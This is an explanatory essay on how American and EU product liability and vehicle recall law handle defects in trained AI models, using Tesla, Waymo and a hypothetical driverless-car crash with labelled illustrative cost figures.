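# Product liability and recalls when a defect was learned rather than programmed

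## How product liability, recalls and learned behaviour work

Product liability law makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. Recall law is separate and requires makers to put right dangerous products that people already have. Courts and legislatures developed both for goods like trucks and carburettors, whose properties somebody had specified. Many products now contain a trained model, which is software whose behaviour comes from data. A car with such a model may brake late for a cyclist even though no engineer wrote an instruction to do so. Trained models also run factory machinery, so a model can cause a flaw even in a product that contains no computer.

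### A written rule and a trained one

Programmed behaviour is what a system does because of instructions that a person wrote and can point to. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that makes a car brake fully when an obstacle is less than 15 metres away. The car then approaches a stalled van at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). If braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 225/12, or just under 19 metres. It starts braking only 15 metres away, so it hits the van at almost 7 metres per second. The engineer can then point to the line of code and the number in it, look up who chose the number, and calculate that a threshold of 20 metres would have prevented this crash.

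Another maker trains its brake controller on driving data. Its engineers collect a large number N of recorded moments. For each moment i they have the sensor readings x_i and the force y_i with which a human driver braked. The controller is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Training means changing θ little by little so as to shrink the average error,

(1/N) Σ [f(x_i; θ) − y_i]²

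until the controller brakes much as the drivers did. Engineers call the resulting mapping from what the system senses to what it does a policy. What the car does because of parameters fitted in this way is learned behaviour. No 15 and no 20 appears anywhere in θ as a braking distance. The controller may act as though it had a threshold, but that threshold can shift with the light, with the shape of the obstacle, or with something in the picture that nobody thought of.

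If this car hits the van, its engineers can examine the sensor log, the exact version of the model, the recordings used to train it, the error formula and the test results. They can run the log through the model again, change the van's colour in the images and see whether the braking changes. They may find that the recordings included very few stationary vans at dusk. But they cannot trace the weak braking to one wrong parameter, because it came from the parameters acting together. They also cannot work out a repair by hand, so they have to add recordings, retrain the model and test it. The new parameters may alter the braking in situations that don't involve vans.

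Large conventional programs can also be hard to trace, so the contrast is less clean in a real car than in a toy controller. Tesla nonetheless provides a fairly close pair of examples. In January 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars over a function it called "rolling stop". Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), its filing with the American vehicle regulator, describes the cause as seven written conditions. For example, the driver had to have enabled the function, the car had to be moving below 5.6 mph, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If all seven conditions held, the car rolled through an all-way stop without halting. The filing also identifies the software release that introduced the function, in October 2020, and the one that would disable it. Two of the conditions were that the car had detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or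 cyclists nearby, so even this written rule depended on perception software.

The learned counterpart came in August 2023, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, live-streamed a drive with version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Kothari's (2023) *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* reported Musk's statement that no line of code instructed the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed, drove over the painted marker and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, responded that only 0.5 percent of human drivers stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. Musk added that Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. He was promoting a product, and his statement about code may not be true of every part of the car. But it is consistent with the release notes, which, according to Electrek's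 *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe a single neural network for city streets in place of more than 300,000 lines of code.

The two rolling stops would look much alike to a bystander. Tesla could explain the earlier one by naming a feature, a list of conditions and a date. Its engineers had a less precise explanation for the later one, based on a plausible account of how people drive in the videos.

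### Frozen, updated, learning and mixed systems

Most products with a trained model contain a frozen one, whose parameters stay fixed after the sale until the manufacturer releases a new version. The car that braked late on Friday has the same policy on Monday, and so does every other car with that version. The word "learning" misleads many people about this.

Many makers replace their frozen models from time to time. They gather recordings from products in use, train new parameters on their own computers, test the result and send it out. The products' behaviour then changes in steps, each on a specific date and as the result of a company decision.

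In continual learning, a product's parameters keep changing after deployment as it processes new data. Two machines that were identical when they left the factory can end up with different parameters, and those that led to an injury may be gone by the time anyone investigates, unless the machine kept a copy.

A product can also mix learned parts with written rules. A car might combine the trained brake controller with a coded instruction to brake fully whenever anything comes within 10 metres. The same car can be both mixed and updated, because mixing describes how the product is built, while freezing, updating and continual learning describe whether and how its learned parts change over time.

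Waymo's driverless taxis are of that kind, and the company has the most public documentation on this point. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which an automated evaluator flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives as training data and tests the retrained software in simulation. The new version goes into the cars only when Waymo's safety review finds no unreasonable risk. The company calls this "continuous learning", but the learning takes place away from the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same sequence of retraining, validation and release.

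Both accounts also mention a separate onboard layer that checks each path the learned driver proposes. In the 2026 account, this layer applies hard limits from physics and traffic law, but Waymo describes it as AI-based too, with techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). A crash investigator therefore could not assume that the checking layer has readable rules.

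Other companies rely more on a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images into driving commands. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that competitors' growing reliance on such systems brings risks. He has a commercial interest in that view. When a model changes matters legally at least as much as its architecture, and Tesla's numbered releases follow the same pattern of freezing a model and periodically replacing it. Most factory machines and medical devices with trained models appear to follow it too, since a maker can only test a version that doesn't change.

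### Compensation for harm

Modern American product liability took shape in 1965, when the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law courts often adopt, endorsed section 402A. This rule makes the seller of a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller "exercised all possible care". Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning that the injured person need not prove the seller was careless. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter that reprints the rule, reports that the vast majority of states have adopted it.

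Strict liability still leaves many accidents uncompensated. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered bodily injury or property damage, and that the defect caused it. If the van had swung into the lane 5 metres ahead of the car, no brake controller could have stopped the car in time, so a bad threshold in the code would not have caused the collision, though it might have made the impact harder.

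The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, the institute's replacement for section 402A, sorts defects into three categories. A manufacturing defect is a unit's departure from its intended design, such as a parameter file corrupted by a storage fault in one car. A design defect is shared by every unit made to that design, as it would be by every car with the 15-metre rule. Courts judge designs by what ordinary users expect or by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. The third category is inadequate instructions or warnings, such as a maker's failure to tell drivers that the system often misses stationary vehicles. The European Union's new directive, which begins to apply in December 2026, instead has one general definition of defect.

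Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* applies the American categories of product defect to a hypothetical system that reads MRI scans. If the system is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker doesn't disclose this, a misdiagnosed patient could allege a failure to warn. If it keeps learning after the sale, and gets better at spotting some abnormalities but much worse at others, the patient could allege a design defect, because its designers should have built it to develop differently. If the maker promised that the system would learn from radiologists' corrections but forgot to include that feature, the product differs from what the maker meant to build, which suggests a manufacturing defect.

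The exercise shows that the old categories can cover learned behaviour. However, two of its three cases concern a system that keeps learning after it is sold, which few products on the market do. The more common case, which is in some ways harder, is a frozen model with the same parameters in every unit that does something nobody intended.

### The duty to remove a danger

Recall law starts from the risk a product poses. For vehicles in the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 30102* defines "defect" to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". The word "performance" matters for learned behaviour because it refers to what the car does. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30118. Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety must notify the government and the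 owners. If the manufacturer does not act, the government can order notice and a remedy.

The responsible agency is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In guidance on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) took the position that software is vehicle equipment and includes the "programs, instructions, code, and data" that operate a computer. That wording seems broad enough to cover a file of parameters. The guidance describes two ways to establish a defect. The first is to show a significant number of failures in normal operation, where "significant" means little more than not trivial. This requires no engineering explanation. The second is to identify a root cause, which establishes a software defect even if nothing has failed yet.

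The guidance is not binding, and NHTSA can revise it, but it relies on federal appeals court decisions from the 1970s. An engineer who notices the 15-metre threshold in the programmed brake controller's code has found a root cause, and the maker can recall the cars before the first crash. A trained controller's tendency to brake late does not appear in any line of code, so regulators will more often depend on the performance record, which takes time to build up. Once the failures are on record, though, nobody has to explain why the model produced them.

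A recall does not require that anyone has been hurt. In one decision that NHTSA cites, about carburettors that could cause engine fires, the court described the statute's purpose as preventing serious injuries "before they occur". Even an "exceedingly small" number of future injuries made that risk unreasonable. The defect must concern safety, and NHTSA's guide for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, excludes faulty air conditioners and poor paint. If a vehicle defect qualifies, the manufacturer repairs the vehicle, replaces it or refunds the price less depreciation. If the manufacturer contests a recall order in court, the agency bears the burden of proof.

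### One failure, two answers

Product liability law and recall law serve different purposes, so the same failure can count as a defect under one and have no consequence under the other. Tesla recalled cars programmed to make rolling stops, although it knew of no crash or injury caused by the feature. A driver whose car had only rolled through a stop sign had no injury to claim for. Conversely, someone injured by the car with the corrupted parameter file may well have a claim for a manufacturing defect, but NHTSA generally looks for faults in a group of vehicles, and a single damaged file does not suggest one.

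Product liability claims and recalls can also differ in the evidence they require. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, which CALI reprints, the rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup came apart in a 1999 crash, and the two sides disputed whether this caused the collision or resulted from it. A jury awarded the owner $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the part departed from Ford's specifications. The court held that in Texas a product failure "standing alone" is not generally proof of a defect. NHTSA, by contrast, takes the position that a performance record can be enough. A fleet of cars that repeatedly brakes late for vans could therefore warrant a recall while a single injured driver in Texas is still struggling to identify what is wrong with his car.

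A recall repairs cars but does not compensate anyone who was injured, and a damages award does not fix the rest of the fleet. Federal law therefore gives owners the recall remedy in addition to any other rights they have.

Any legal regime that deals with learned behaviour has to settle three questions. The first is whether the defect is the parameters, the data behind them, the maker's choices in training, or the car's conduct on the road. The second is who must prove what, which matters a great deal when the maker holds the logs and training records and the injured person has only the wrecked car. The third is what counts as a cure. Tesla could cure its rolling stop, which was programmed, by switching the function off, but a maker that retrains a brake controller still has to find out whether the car now brakes when it should.

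## When learned behaviour is a defect under American law

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is travelling along a city street at dusk when a man crosses ahead of it, carrying a sheet of plywood that hides most of his body. The car's planner, the trained software that chooses its path and speed, handles ordinary pedestrians well, but almost nobody in its training recordings looked like this. It responds to him as it would to a board standing at the roadside, so the car keeps its speed, hits him and breaks his leg. The sensors and brakes worked properly. Because the planner does not keep learning once deployed, any other car in the fleet would probably have done the same.

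American courts have several tests for whether such a car is defective, and the tests can give different answers about this crash. States differ in which tests they use.

### The "intended design" of a trained planner

The man's most attractive claim is a manufacturing defect, because he would not have to show that the maker was careless or that a better design existed. He would have to show a departure from the intended design, so the claim depends on what the intended design of a trained planner is.

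The maker will probably point to the released parameter file. Its engineers can compare the file in the car with the release, bit by bit. If the two match, there is no departure and the man loses.

He might instead rely on the maker's plan for the training run. Suppose the plan called for 5,000 recordings of people carrying bulky loads, and a faulty script left them out. The release would then depart from the plan, even though the car matches the release. Brookings treated a similar case, the MRI reader whose maker forgot to include a promised feature, as a possible manufacturing defect. He could not make this argument if the maker never planned to include such recordings.

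The man's boldest argument is that the intended design was the behaviour itself, since the maker surely intended its cars to yield to people. But this would turn almost every design defect into a manufacturing defect, because the engineer who wrote the rule about braking at 15 metres also intended the car to stop in time.

A recent ruling suggests that courts will resist treating learned behaviour as a manufacturing defect. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, in the Southern District of Florida, arose from a crash in which a Tesla killed a bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Benavides Leon's estate and a second victim, Dillon Angulo, sued Tesla. In June 2025 the judge dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but let others proceed (Fortune, 2025). According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by a defence law firm,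 the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's intended design. The judge relied on Florida's distinction between isolated flaws and flaws alleged in a whole product line. By that reasoning, a frozen planner's misjudgment of the same scene in every car would count as a design defect.

### What the maker should have built instead

For a design defect, the Third Restatement requires the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes this requirement as especially demanding and not widely adopted. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, expressly declined to adopt the Third Restatement's product rules. Most courts use some looser weighing of risks and benefits, but their juries are still likely to wonder what the maker should have built instead.

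For the 15-metre rule the answer was a 20-metre rule. The man with the plywood has less obvious options.

He could argue that the maker should have used more training data. An expert can sketch a better machine guard on paper, but a better policy has to be trained before it exists, so he may need the maker's data and computers to show that his alternative works. The maker may add that nobody could have foreseen the plywood. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, argues in Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast interview *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) that makers have to foresee general categories of risk, but not exactly how a particular case will unfold. For example, a developer that trains a diagnostic model only on white men can foresee that it will do badly on other patients. "People partly hidden by what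 they carry" looks like such a category, although the maker will try to define it more narrowly.

Another possibility is a training objective with a heavier penalty for hitting people. This would change the car's behaviour everywhere, and might make it brake for shadows and plastic bags.

A hard-coded guard is easier to argue about. The maker could have written a rule that brakes for any large object moving towards the car's path, regardless of the planner's output. An expert could calculate from the sensor log whether that rule would have stopped the car in time, but would still have to estimate how often it would brake unnecessarily.

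Finally, the maker could have kept its cars off such streets after dark. That restriction requires no retraining, and this kind of argument got the *Benavides* plaintiffs to a jury. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the court held jurors could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed for, including the two-lane street where the crash happened. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists two other alleged defects: a driver locked out by the monitoring system could re-engage Autopilot at once by shifting into park and back into drive, and the system failed to warn or brake when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian. The jury awarded $242 million, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

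None of those three theories required anyone to find a faulty parameter. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) makes a similar point about older programs that killed people, where establishing fault did not require finding the faulty line. It helped the *Benavides* plaintiffs that Tesla's engineers had made choices about roads and driver monitoring that a jury could understand. A claimant whose only complaint is that the planner misread one scene has less to show a jury.

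### One crash or the whole fleet

Retraining can prevent one kind of injury and cause another, so the result of a risk-utility comparison depends on how much of the car's driving the comparison covers. The invented figures below describe one year of driving by the whole fleet, with an average cost of $400,000 per injured pedestrian and $50,000 per person hurt in a rear-end collision. The retrained release has learned from thousands of extra recordings of people with bulky loads. It stops for more hidden pedestrians, but it also brakes for harmless objects, and other cars run into it from behind. The guarded release keeps the current planner and adds a written braking rule that works only at low speed.

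| Driver | Pedestrians injured | People hurt in rear-end collisions | Cost of injuries | Cost of the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current release | 40 | 60 | $19.0m | none | $19.0m |
| Retrained release | 30 | 160 | $20.0m | $0.5m | $20.5m |
| Guarded release | 32 | 80 | $16.8m | $0.5m | $17.3m |
| Careful humans, same distance | 70 | 100 | $33.0m | none | $33.0m |

Suppose engineers run the recorded sensor data from the plywood crash through the retrained release, and this release stops. If the jury looks only at this crash, the current release seems plainly defective, because the maker could have prevented the injury to the man's leg by retraining.

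If the maker had released the retrained version instead, people hurt in the additional rear-end collisions could have pointed to the current release as the safer alternative. If each crash is judged separately, both releases are defective, and the maker would be liable whichever it chose. A lawsuit always begins with a crash that the chosen design failed to prevent, so the comparison unfairly favours the rejected design.

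Across the fleet, retraining saves 10 × $400,000 = $4.0 million in pedestrian injuries. It adds 100 × $50,000 = $5.0 million in rear-end injuries and costs $0.5 million to carry out. It therefore leaves people $1.5 million worse off and is not a reasonable alternative. This result is fragile. If c is the average cost of a rear-end injury, retraining breaks even when

4,000,000 = 100c + 500,000

so c = $35,000. Below that figure the retrained release is the better design. Whether the planner was defective could thus turn on the price a jury puts on whiplash.

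The wording of the Third Restatement favours the fleet comparison because it covers the foreseeable "risks of harm posed by the product", not only the risk that materialised. Some legal scholars have also proposed judging AI systems by their average performance. The maker could still be liable under this approach. In the example, the guarded release is $1.7 million a year better than the current one, so a claimant who proposes the guard can show a defect.

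He must then show that the defect caused his injury. This depends on the facts of the single crash, so good fleet data would not help him. If the plywood crash happened at a speed where the guard would not have worked, he recovers nothing on this theory, even though he has proved that the car was defective.

The totals also don't show who gets hurt. Compared with the retrained release, the current one hurts fewer people in vehicles, some of them the maker's customers, but more pedestrians. Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, would allow an ordinary negligence claim against a manufacturer that fails to treat consumers and bystanders equally in its designs. The example follows that principle because it counts costs the same way for everyone, but a maker would violate it by giving less weight to a pedestrian's broken leg because pedestrians don't buy its cars.

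### The careful human driver

Lawyers also disagree about whether to compare the machine with another machine or with a person. The current release in the example does much better than careful humans over a year of driving, but it did worse in the plywood crash because an attentive driver would have noticed the legs below the plywood.

In the interview, Geistfeld tentatively suggested that an AI agent dealing with people in a shared environment should behave as a reasonable person would. His main example was online financial agents, whose purpose is to save human labour rather than to make the world safer. A court could then judge the agent's conduct without examining its internal workings, much as it judges a person without seeing their thoughts. Under the same approach, the man with the plywood could make his case with a video of the crash.

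The weakness of comparing an autonomous vehicle with a human driver is that machines and people fail in different situations. Suppose a planner prevents a hundred ordinary collisions and causes ten strange ones. If courts make the comparison one crash at a time, its maker loses all ten cases and gets no credit for the hundred. Marchant (2012) raised this problem early, asking how much weight a jury deciding one crash case should give to the vehicle's overall comparative safety. He also expected courts to be harsh on a manufacturer that replaced a safer conventional vehicle with a riskier autonomous one.

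The human standard can also be too lenient. The current release has a better record than human drivers on both kinds of injury in the table, but a cheap guard would make it safer still. A better record than the average driver's therefore does not show that the design is reasonable, although an error that no attentive driver would make is good evidence of a problem.

### Expectations and malfunctions

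Most people expect a car not to run over a man crossing in front of it, so a claim under section 402A's consumer-expectations test seems simple. According to WSHB, Florida has let claimants choose between this test and the risk-utility test since 2015.

A trained planner is most likely to fail in rare scenes, where people may have no settled expectations. In *Harcourt v. Tesla*, which Notice Registry summarises, a toddler climbed into his mother's new Model X and started it, and the car struck her. A California appeal court held that ordinary consumers could not form minimum safety expectations about such an unusual event in so complex a vehicle. The mother had waived the risk-benefit theory, so her case ended. A court could decide the plywood crash either way. It is within everyone's experience if it is described as a car hitting a pedestrian. The maker would describe it as an unusual shape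 at dusk and argue that consumers know nothing about how planners handle those.

Peck still predicts that over-the-air updates, hidden capabilities and hacking will push the law towards the test of reasonable consumer expectations, and that the requirement of an alternative design "will have a short shelf life". Marketing also shapes what people expect. The *Benavides* plaintiffs criticised the name "Autopilot", which many critics consider misleading about what the system can do.

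*Restatement Third, Torts*, a commentary, points out that consumer expectations also survive in section 3 of the Third Restatement, which lawyers call the malfunction doctrine. It lets a jury infer a defect that nobody has identified if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. Because the car had no driver, the man can rule out driver error, a common alternative cause. It is harder to say whether an error in a rare scene ordinarily results from a defect, since even a well-designed planner will make some errors. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) describes a ruling that rejected the doctrine because the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. A maker that discloses its planner's weakness with half-hidden pedestrians might try the same defence.

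The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed the doctrine further in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026). Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off without cause and made her crash. The court refused to let her rely on section 3 because the car was still available and nobody had done the further inspection that her own expert recommended. It acknowledged that other courts are split on this. A frozen model is usually available too, since the maker has copies, but inspecting its parameters may reveal very little.

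### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

In July 2026 Geistfeld argued in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that section 3 could have the opposite effect and make AI developers liable far too often. The American Law Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, has the article's abstract.

1. The Third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and therefore from what the maker manifestly intended.
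2. Virtually all malfunctions of physical goods come from manufacturing defects, so the Third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from manifest intent as well.
3. The maker of a physical safety device intends it to meet a specification. An airbag should inflate in response to certain physical triggers. If it does that and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.
4. AI developers typically code safety goals as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". What they manifestly intend is therefore the safe outcome itself.
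5. Every harm that such a safety measure was supposed to prevent is then a malfunction, and the developer is strictly liable for it, however careful the design and however unavoidable the failure.

Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax because it penalises developers for adding safety measures that are less than perfect. In the fleet example, suppose the current release has no goal of this kind and nobody can prove it defective, so its maker pays nothing. If the maker adds the guard, coded as "do not hit pedestrians", and the 32 remaining pedestrian injuries count as malfunctions, the maker will owe $12.8 million in damages on top of the $0.5 million for the guard. It would be $13.3 million worse off, even though the guard would make society as a whole $1.7 million better off.

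He proposes returning to section 402A, which he reads as a warranty, imposed by tort law, against malfunctions that frustrate consumer expectations. The test would be whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of inherent dangers do not expect all risk to disappear, so a crash alone would not prove a malfunction.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A goal such as "do not crash" may well appear in a requirements document or a coded guard, but training objectives usually look different. The brake controller described earlier was trained to minimise its average deviation from human drivers, and crashes did not figure in the formula. Engineers who train a planner by reward might instead maximise the average of

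progress − c × (1 if the car hits something, 0 otherwise)

where c is a penalty they choose. If a path adds one chance in a thousand of a collision, this objective still favours it whenever the extra progress is worth more than c/1000. The engineers have coded a trade-off between speed and collisions. A court that took their intent from this formula could not conclude that they intended zero crashes.

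The objective coded into a system can be far from the outcome people want. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the example of a healthcare algorithm whose designers used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, which led the system to give patients biased access to care. This example weakens the support that Geistfeld's position might otherwise get from Hilbert's argument that every machine-learning system begins with an objective that a human specified.

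The step to strict liability also has problems. A bicycle helmet, too, is meant to prevent head injuries, but few people would say it malfunctions whenever a cyclist suffers one in a violent crash. Courts could likewise decline to treat every failure to meet an AI developer's safety goals as a malfunction. In *Benavides*, the manufacturing claim failed even though Tesla presumably intended its cars not to hit people. That ruling did not concern section 3, so Geistfeld's prediction may yet come true. The tax would also matter less where claimants can prove that leaving out the guard was a design defect, because the maker would then face liability with or without the guard.

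The history behind the remedy is disputed. According to Pushaw, scholars have generally accepted George Priest's account that the founders of section 402A wanted only to make recovery easier for manufacturing defects, though various commentators have criticised parts of it. Geistfeld, who defended a warranty reading of design-defect law in an earlier paper, builds on a reexamination by Michael Green. Judges could adopt Geistfeld's test for practical reasons whichever history is right.

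A more serious objection is that the man with the plywood never received a warning. A passenger who reads that the planner sometimes misses half-hidden pedestrians can decide not to ride, but a pedestrian has no such choice. It seems odd that a notice to passengers would reduce what the maker owes him. Geistfeld's 2017 principle of equal treatment might protect him, but through a negligence claim, which is harder to prove.

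### The case for strict liability

Many scholars would welcome the result that Geistfeld fears. He summarises their reasoning in another article, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract is on LexBlog. They argue that because AI decisions are opaque, injured people will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect. If companies had to pay for all the injuries their systems cause, they would have sufficient reason to make those systems safe, and their liability insurance would compensate the victims. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that the rule would also be fairer, because it would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit. The original reasons for strict liability apply here too. Sharkey recounts that manufacturers were better placed to test products and prevent accidents, that they could spread losses through insurance or prices,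 and that injured people struggled to prove what had gone wrong inside a factory.

The fleet example supports part of this case. If the maker must pay for every injury, the current release costs it $19.0 million a year, the retrained one $20.5 million and the guarded one $17.3 million. It will choose the guarded release even if no claimant thinks of a guard. Strict liability leaves comparing the releases to the company that has the data. It also removes the perfection tax, because the maker pays for pedestrian injuries with or without the guard. The bad incentive in Geistfeld's argument arises only when liability depends on having a safety measure.

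One objection to strict liability is that it could raise fares and keep people in more dangerous cars. In the same table, it adds $19.0 million to the cost of running the safer fleet, while careful human drivers cause $33.0 million in injuries over the same distance and are generally not liable for them. Henderson (2026) argues in *Rethinking Robot Liability* that no current theory of tort law could justify a strict rule just for AI. He also thinks existing doctrines work better than their critics suggest, and notes that an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. Geistfeld objects that the mainstream theory overlooks how much more it would cost to compensate people through insurance if liability expanded.

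These arguments leave open the empirical questions of how much strict liability would raise prices and how many people it would keep in ordinary cars. The incentive argument seems strong for driverless cars, since crashes are easy to count and only the maker can compare releases properly. The two camps are also closer than the phrase "perfection tax" suggests. In the interview, Geistfeld said he expected some black-box cases to require "targeted rules of strict liability". Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, in an abstract that LexBlog also carries, favour negligence, products liability, strict liability or legislation depending on the use and the harm.

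### Whether software is a product

All these tests apply only to products. A planner inside a car raises little difficulty, because the car is a product and the planner is part of it. Whether software is itself a product matters more when a company supplies the planner alone, or when the harm comes from an app.

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, or another item whose distribution and use are sufficiently analogous to those of such property. According to the American Law Institute, the Third Circuit once applied that definition to hold that a piece of software was not a product under New Jersey's liability statute. Decisions since 2025 have been more favourable to claimants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a chatbot and the suicide of a 14-year-old, the court let product claims proceed. According to Hilbert, the ruling treats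 the whole chatbot as a product. According to Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), it allows claims about design features, such as poor age checks, but rejects claims about what the chatbot said. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge similarly distinguished a platform's design from its decisions to publish content, and a jury then awarded compensatory and punitive damages. An abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) describes American courts as increasingly applying products liability to AI.

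The line between design and content works poorly for a planner sold separately, because everything such a model produces is information. In the interview, Geistfeld suggested a better criterion, which is whether a court can evaluate the product apart from the maker's conduct. He said tangibility mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are "baked into the product", which makes that evaluation possible. A frozen planner meets that criterion well. Sharkey would instead treat AI as a product because it can cause such widespread harm.

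### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute (ALI) hopes to bring some order to this area. *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a project limited to bodily injury and property damage. The project will produce "principles" rather than a restatement because there are too few decisions to summarise. Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale are drafting them. The institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists advisers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in *K.G.M.* Only members and participants can read the drafts.

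Geistfeld described the direction of the work in May 2026. Ordinary tort law would apply to AI models and systems, and anyone who distributes or releases one would owe a duty of reasonable care. The extent of the duty would depend on what each company controls. The developer of a base model would be responsible for its training data, a company that fine-tunes the model for the data it adds, and whoever runs the system commercially for monitoring it. In the plywood case, the company that trained the planner would be responsible for the missing recordings, even if another company operated the cars.

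Some of the hardest parts of the project remain unsettled. The advisers responded "lukewarmly" to the first attempt to separate products from services, and the reporters redrafted it. They had not yet worked through causation, which Geistfeld expects to be among the most contentious issues. He compares it with drug cases, in which experts may know that 3 percent of patients suffer a side effect without knowing why a particular patient did. His article on the perfection tax does not represent the institute's position. He said the project will easily take a decade, though courts may cite preliminary drafts well before then.

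## What the new EU directive makes companies liable for

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly counts software as a product and has a single definition of a defect. American courts use several definitions and still disagree about whether software is a product. The directive replaces one from 1985 and, like it, imposes strict liability. Each of the 27 member states must write the rules into its own law and, with few exceptions, may not make them stricter or more lenient.

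The adopted text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) opens with 64 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles' purpose. The sentence that deals most directly with learned behaviour is in a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

### Software, information and free models

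Under Recital 13, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells only the planning software for a driverless car therefore sells a product. An American court might still have to decide whether such software is a product.

The Directive does not treat information as a product, and the recital gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The Directive therefore does not cover a book that lists a poisonous mushroom as edible, but it does cover an app that misidentifies the mushroom in a photograph. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer in text. The chatbot's maker can argue that the harm came from information. The claimant can reply that the recital excludes the content of files, whereas the chatbot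 produced its answer by running. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

A deployed model almost certainly counts as software, because once a robot loads the parameter file, the numbers in it determine how the robot's arm moves. While the file is only stored on a disk, it does no more harm than printed source code.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A researcher who posts a trained model on a public repository is probably exempt. The exemption does not cover a company that charges for its model, or one that takes users' personal data in exchange and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

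Many releases fall between these cases. Companies often give models away to attract customers for paid services, and under the Directive even free supply can count as commercial. Some of their licences also restrict use, whereas Recital 14 describes licences that let anyone run, change and redistribute the software. Januschewsky (2026), writing in *Neue Produkthaftung* as a small-scale Austrian developer, tentatively doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would be exempt. If a manufacturer builds a hobbyist's free model into a robot it sells, an injured person can hold the manufacturer, but not the hobbyist, liable for the model's defects.

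### Which losses count

Suppose a household robot with a trained policy bumps into a visiting neighbour while carrying a kettle and spills boiling water over her and her laptop. She can claim even though she didn't buy the robot, because the Directive protects any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product. Her health insurer may also be able to claim if it has paid her bills and taken over her rights.

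| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burns, medical bills and earnings lost during recovery | Yes | Personal injury and the material losses that follow from it |
| An anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses afterwards | Yes | Medically recognised damage to psychological health |
| The laptop, which she uses for work and at home | Yes | The Directive excludes only property with an exclusively professional use |
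| Family photos on the laptop, without a backup | Yes | Private data |
| A spreadsheet she uses for work and for household bills | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| The robot, which breaks when it falls | No | It is the defective product itself |

The rules for data are narrower than those for property because legislators feared too many lawsuits. If the neighbour can download her photos again at no cost, she has normally suffered no material loss. National law determines whether she receives anything for pain. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old €500 deductible for property damage.

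Under the directive, owners cannot claim for the defective product itself, or for a larger product destroyed by a defective component that its maker built in. If a driverless car crashes because its planner is defective, the owner cannot claim for the car, since the carmaker installed the planner. A cyclist whose bicycle is wrecked in the crash can claim for the bicycle.

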